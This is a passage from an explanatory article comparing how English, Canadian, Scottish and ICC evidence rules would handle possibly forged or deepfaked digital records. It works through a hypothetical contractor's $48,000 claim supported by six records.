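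The Horizon shortfalls came from a faulty system rather than a fabricated evidence chain, but the case shows why independent sources matter. A prosecutor could print many pages of Horizon data that agreed with one another because the same system had produced them all. The Post Office was also not a neutral custodian, since it kept the records, claimed the missing money and prosecuted the defendants.

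Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and leaving out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. Such a reform could have helped the sub-postmasters but would do little about the contractor's records, because a forged email can be stored on a computer that works perfectly.

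A different English rule would matter more to the supplier. In civil cases, a party that receives a document through disclosure is treated as admitting that it is authentic unless the party gives notice that the other side must prove it at trial. The notice is due by the deadline for witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later. The supplier could give notice before obtaining the phone log, but if it missed the deadline, it might have to ask the judge for permission to dispute its manager's supposed signature.

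Canada's rules take some account of who controlled a record. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if a properly working system stored it, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026). Litigator Kelly Friedman told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet this standard.

The Act is slightly stricter than that description suggests. Section 31.1 requires the proponent to offer evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be, a bar about as low as that of Rule 901(a). The presumption, in section 31.3, concerns whether the system that held the document was sound. If there is no evidence to the contrary, a proponent can rely on any of three grounds:

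- the computer was working properly, and there is no other reasonable ground to doubt the system
- the opposing party recorded or stored the document
- someone who is not a party recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and the proponent did not control the process

The second and third grounds resemble the test for an independent source. The phone company's log would qualify under the third, and an email from the supplier's own server would qualify under the second. Unfortunately for the supplier, the first ground is enough by itself, and the contractor's laptop would probably satisfy it. (The federal Act mainly governs criminal cases, but Ontario has similar rules for civil claims.)

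A legislature could adapt the last two grounds to limit circular support. If a party gave a specific reason to doubt a set of records, the proponent would have to produce at least one supporting record that it had not controlled. This rule would catch the contractor if no such record existed, but judges would need discretion to exempt honest people who had no outside records.

### A second source

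Under a much older rule in Scottish criminal law, a conviction cannot rest on one witness alone, however convincing the witness is. Ali quotes the textbook *Raitt on Evidence*, which says that crucial facts must have support from "a second independent source". These facts are that someone committed the crime and that the accused was that person.

If a Scottish prosecutor accused the sales manager of fraud for promising $48,000 with no intention of paying, the contractor's testimony would be one source. The contractor's own calendar entry and invoice could not be the second, because they come from the same person.

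The emails are more difficult because they are a second source only if the manager wrote them and the contractor didn't forge them. In a jury trial, the jury would usually have to decide who wrote them before the court could apply the rule. A forgery good enough to convince the jury would therefore also seem to provide the corroboration. The rule works less well against a witness who can write convincingly in someone else's name than against one who repeats the same story.

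Scotland's High Court has relaxed the rule. In 2023, it held that a victim's distress, if another person saw it, could corroborate the victim's account of a crime. In October 2024, nine judges went further and held that a victim's own statement soon after the event could also corroborate that account. They overruled *Morton v HM Advocate* (1938), which had treated such a statement as coming from the same source as the victim's later testimony.

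There are good reasons for this change, especially in sexual offence cases, where there is often no other witness. What someone says minutes after an event can be better evidence than what they say in court two years later, but its value depends on when they really said it. If courts treat text messages the same way, a message with a forged time could seem to corroborate the sender's account, so the phone company's record of when it was sent would be important.

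None of this would help the roofing supplier in a claim for money, because the Civil Evidence (Scotland) Act 1988 abolished the corroboration requirement in civil cases. A judge who believed the contractor could rule in the contractor's favor without any of the six records. In a prosecution for forgery, the corroboration requirement could even protect the contractor, because prosecutors would need two sources of evidence, though the phone company's log and the supplier's mail server might provide them.

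### Free assessment by judges

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, has no fixed authentication test. Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets judges weigh an item's value as evidence against any unfairness it might cause. The court's rules also forbid judges to legally require corroboration for any crime within its jurisdiction, whereas Scottish criminal law requires it. There is no jury, so judges can admit an exhibit and later give it little weight.

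Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, reports that no ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection that an exhibit is a deepfake, and proposes a way to handle one. It has three stages:

1. The proponent explains what the item is, where it came from and how people collected and preserved it. A central exhibit needs a fuller explanation than a background photograph.
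2. The objector gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, inconsistent versions or a detector alert tied to a particular part of the file. The objector does not have to prove that the item is fake.
3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They might order the proponent to disclose the original file, hear an expert, give the item less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

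Neither the statement that videos can be faked nor an unexplained screenshot of a detector's score would pass the second stage. A missing Content Credential would normally carry no weight, because witnesses in war zones mostly use ordinary phones.

The main criticism is that the second stage could be unfair to defendants. The Rome Statute protects them from any reversal of the burden of proof or "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti answers that giving a reason is different from proving a fact, and that prosecutors must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the objection fails. He compares the requirement to give a reason with the existing duty to give notice of an alibi. He would also lower the threshold when the other side holds the original file.

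That answer is reasonable when the file contains a visible problem or the defence can get the records it needs. It is less convincing when a fake has no obvious fault and the defendant can say only, "I never gave that order." Neither the framework nor the federal committee's list of facts supporting a challenge under Rule 901(c) states whether a specific denial would be enough.

The proposal deals with sets of records better than the federal draft does, because its permitted reasons for doubt include the same source having circulated manipulated material before. If the supplier showed that the contractor had faked the recording, the judges could look more closely at the other five records, even without evidence that AI had made any of them.

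Canadian judges have also received advice on applying existing law to digital evidence. On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance that includes checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect AI evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Under the guidance, which is not binding, judges should assess a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow* (2025), one of the cases the guidance cites, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

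As of late October 2026, Canada had no reported civil rulings on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, according to Mach. AI Justice Atlas' *Canada* (2026), an Oxford survey, refers to numerous criminal cases about deepfakes. Emily Hazlett, a class-action lawyer, told Mach that the cases so far have typically involved defendants who called credible evidence fake.

### The six records under each approach

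The table shows how each measure would apply to the contractor's $48,000 claim if that system's law governed it. In each case, the supplier denies everything but has not yet obtained the phone log.

| Measure | If the contractor forged the records | If the records are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's duty on lawyers | A careful lawyer might discover the missing call and refuse to offer the recording | The contractor pays for some extra checks |
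| New York Senate bill | The manager's denial could trigger the higher standard for all six | The same denial could keep out real evidence |
| New York Assembly bill | Little effect unless someone shows that AI created a record | Little effect, unless the contractor used AI to enhance the recording |
| India's certificate | All six could receive accurate certificates | All six could receive accurate certificates |
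| England's rules | The supplier must give notice in time to dispute them | The same |
| Scotland's corroboration rule | No effect in a civil claim | No effect in a civil claim |
| Canada's rules on electronic documents | Probably admitted, with their weight left for later | Probably admitted, with their weight left for later |
| Dashti's proposal for the ICC | A specific fault in one record could lead to a review of all six | The contractor might have to hand over original files |

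The Indian, English and Canadian rules treat the forger and the honest contractor almost identically, because both can produce working devices and intact files. A court in any of those countries would still need something like the phone company's log to tell them apart.
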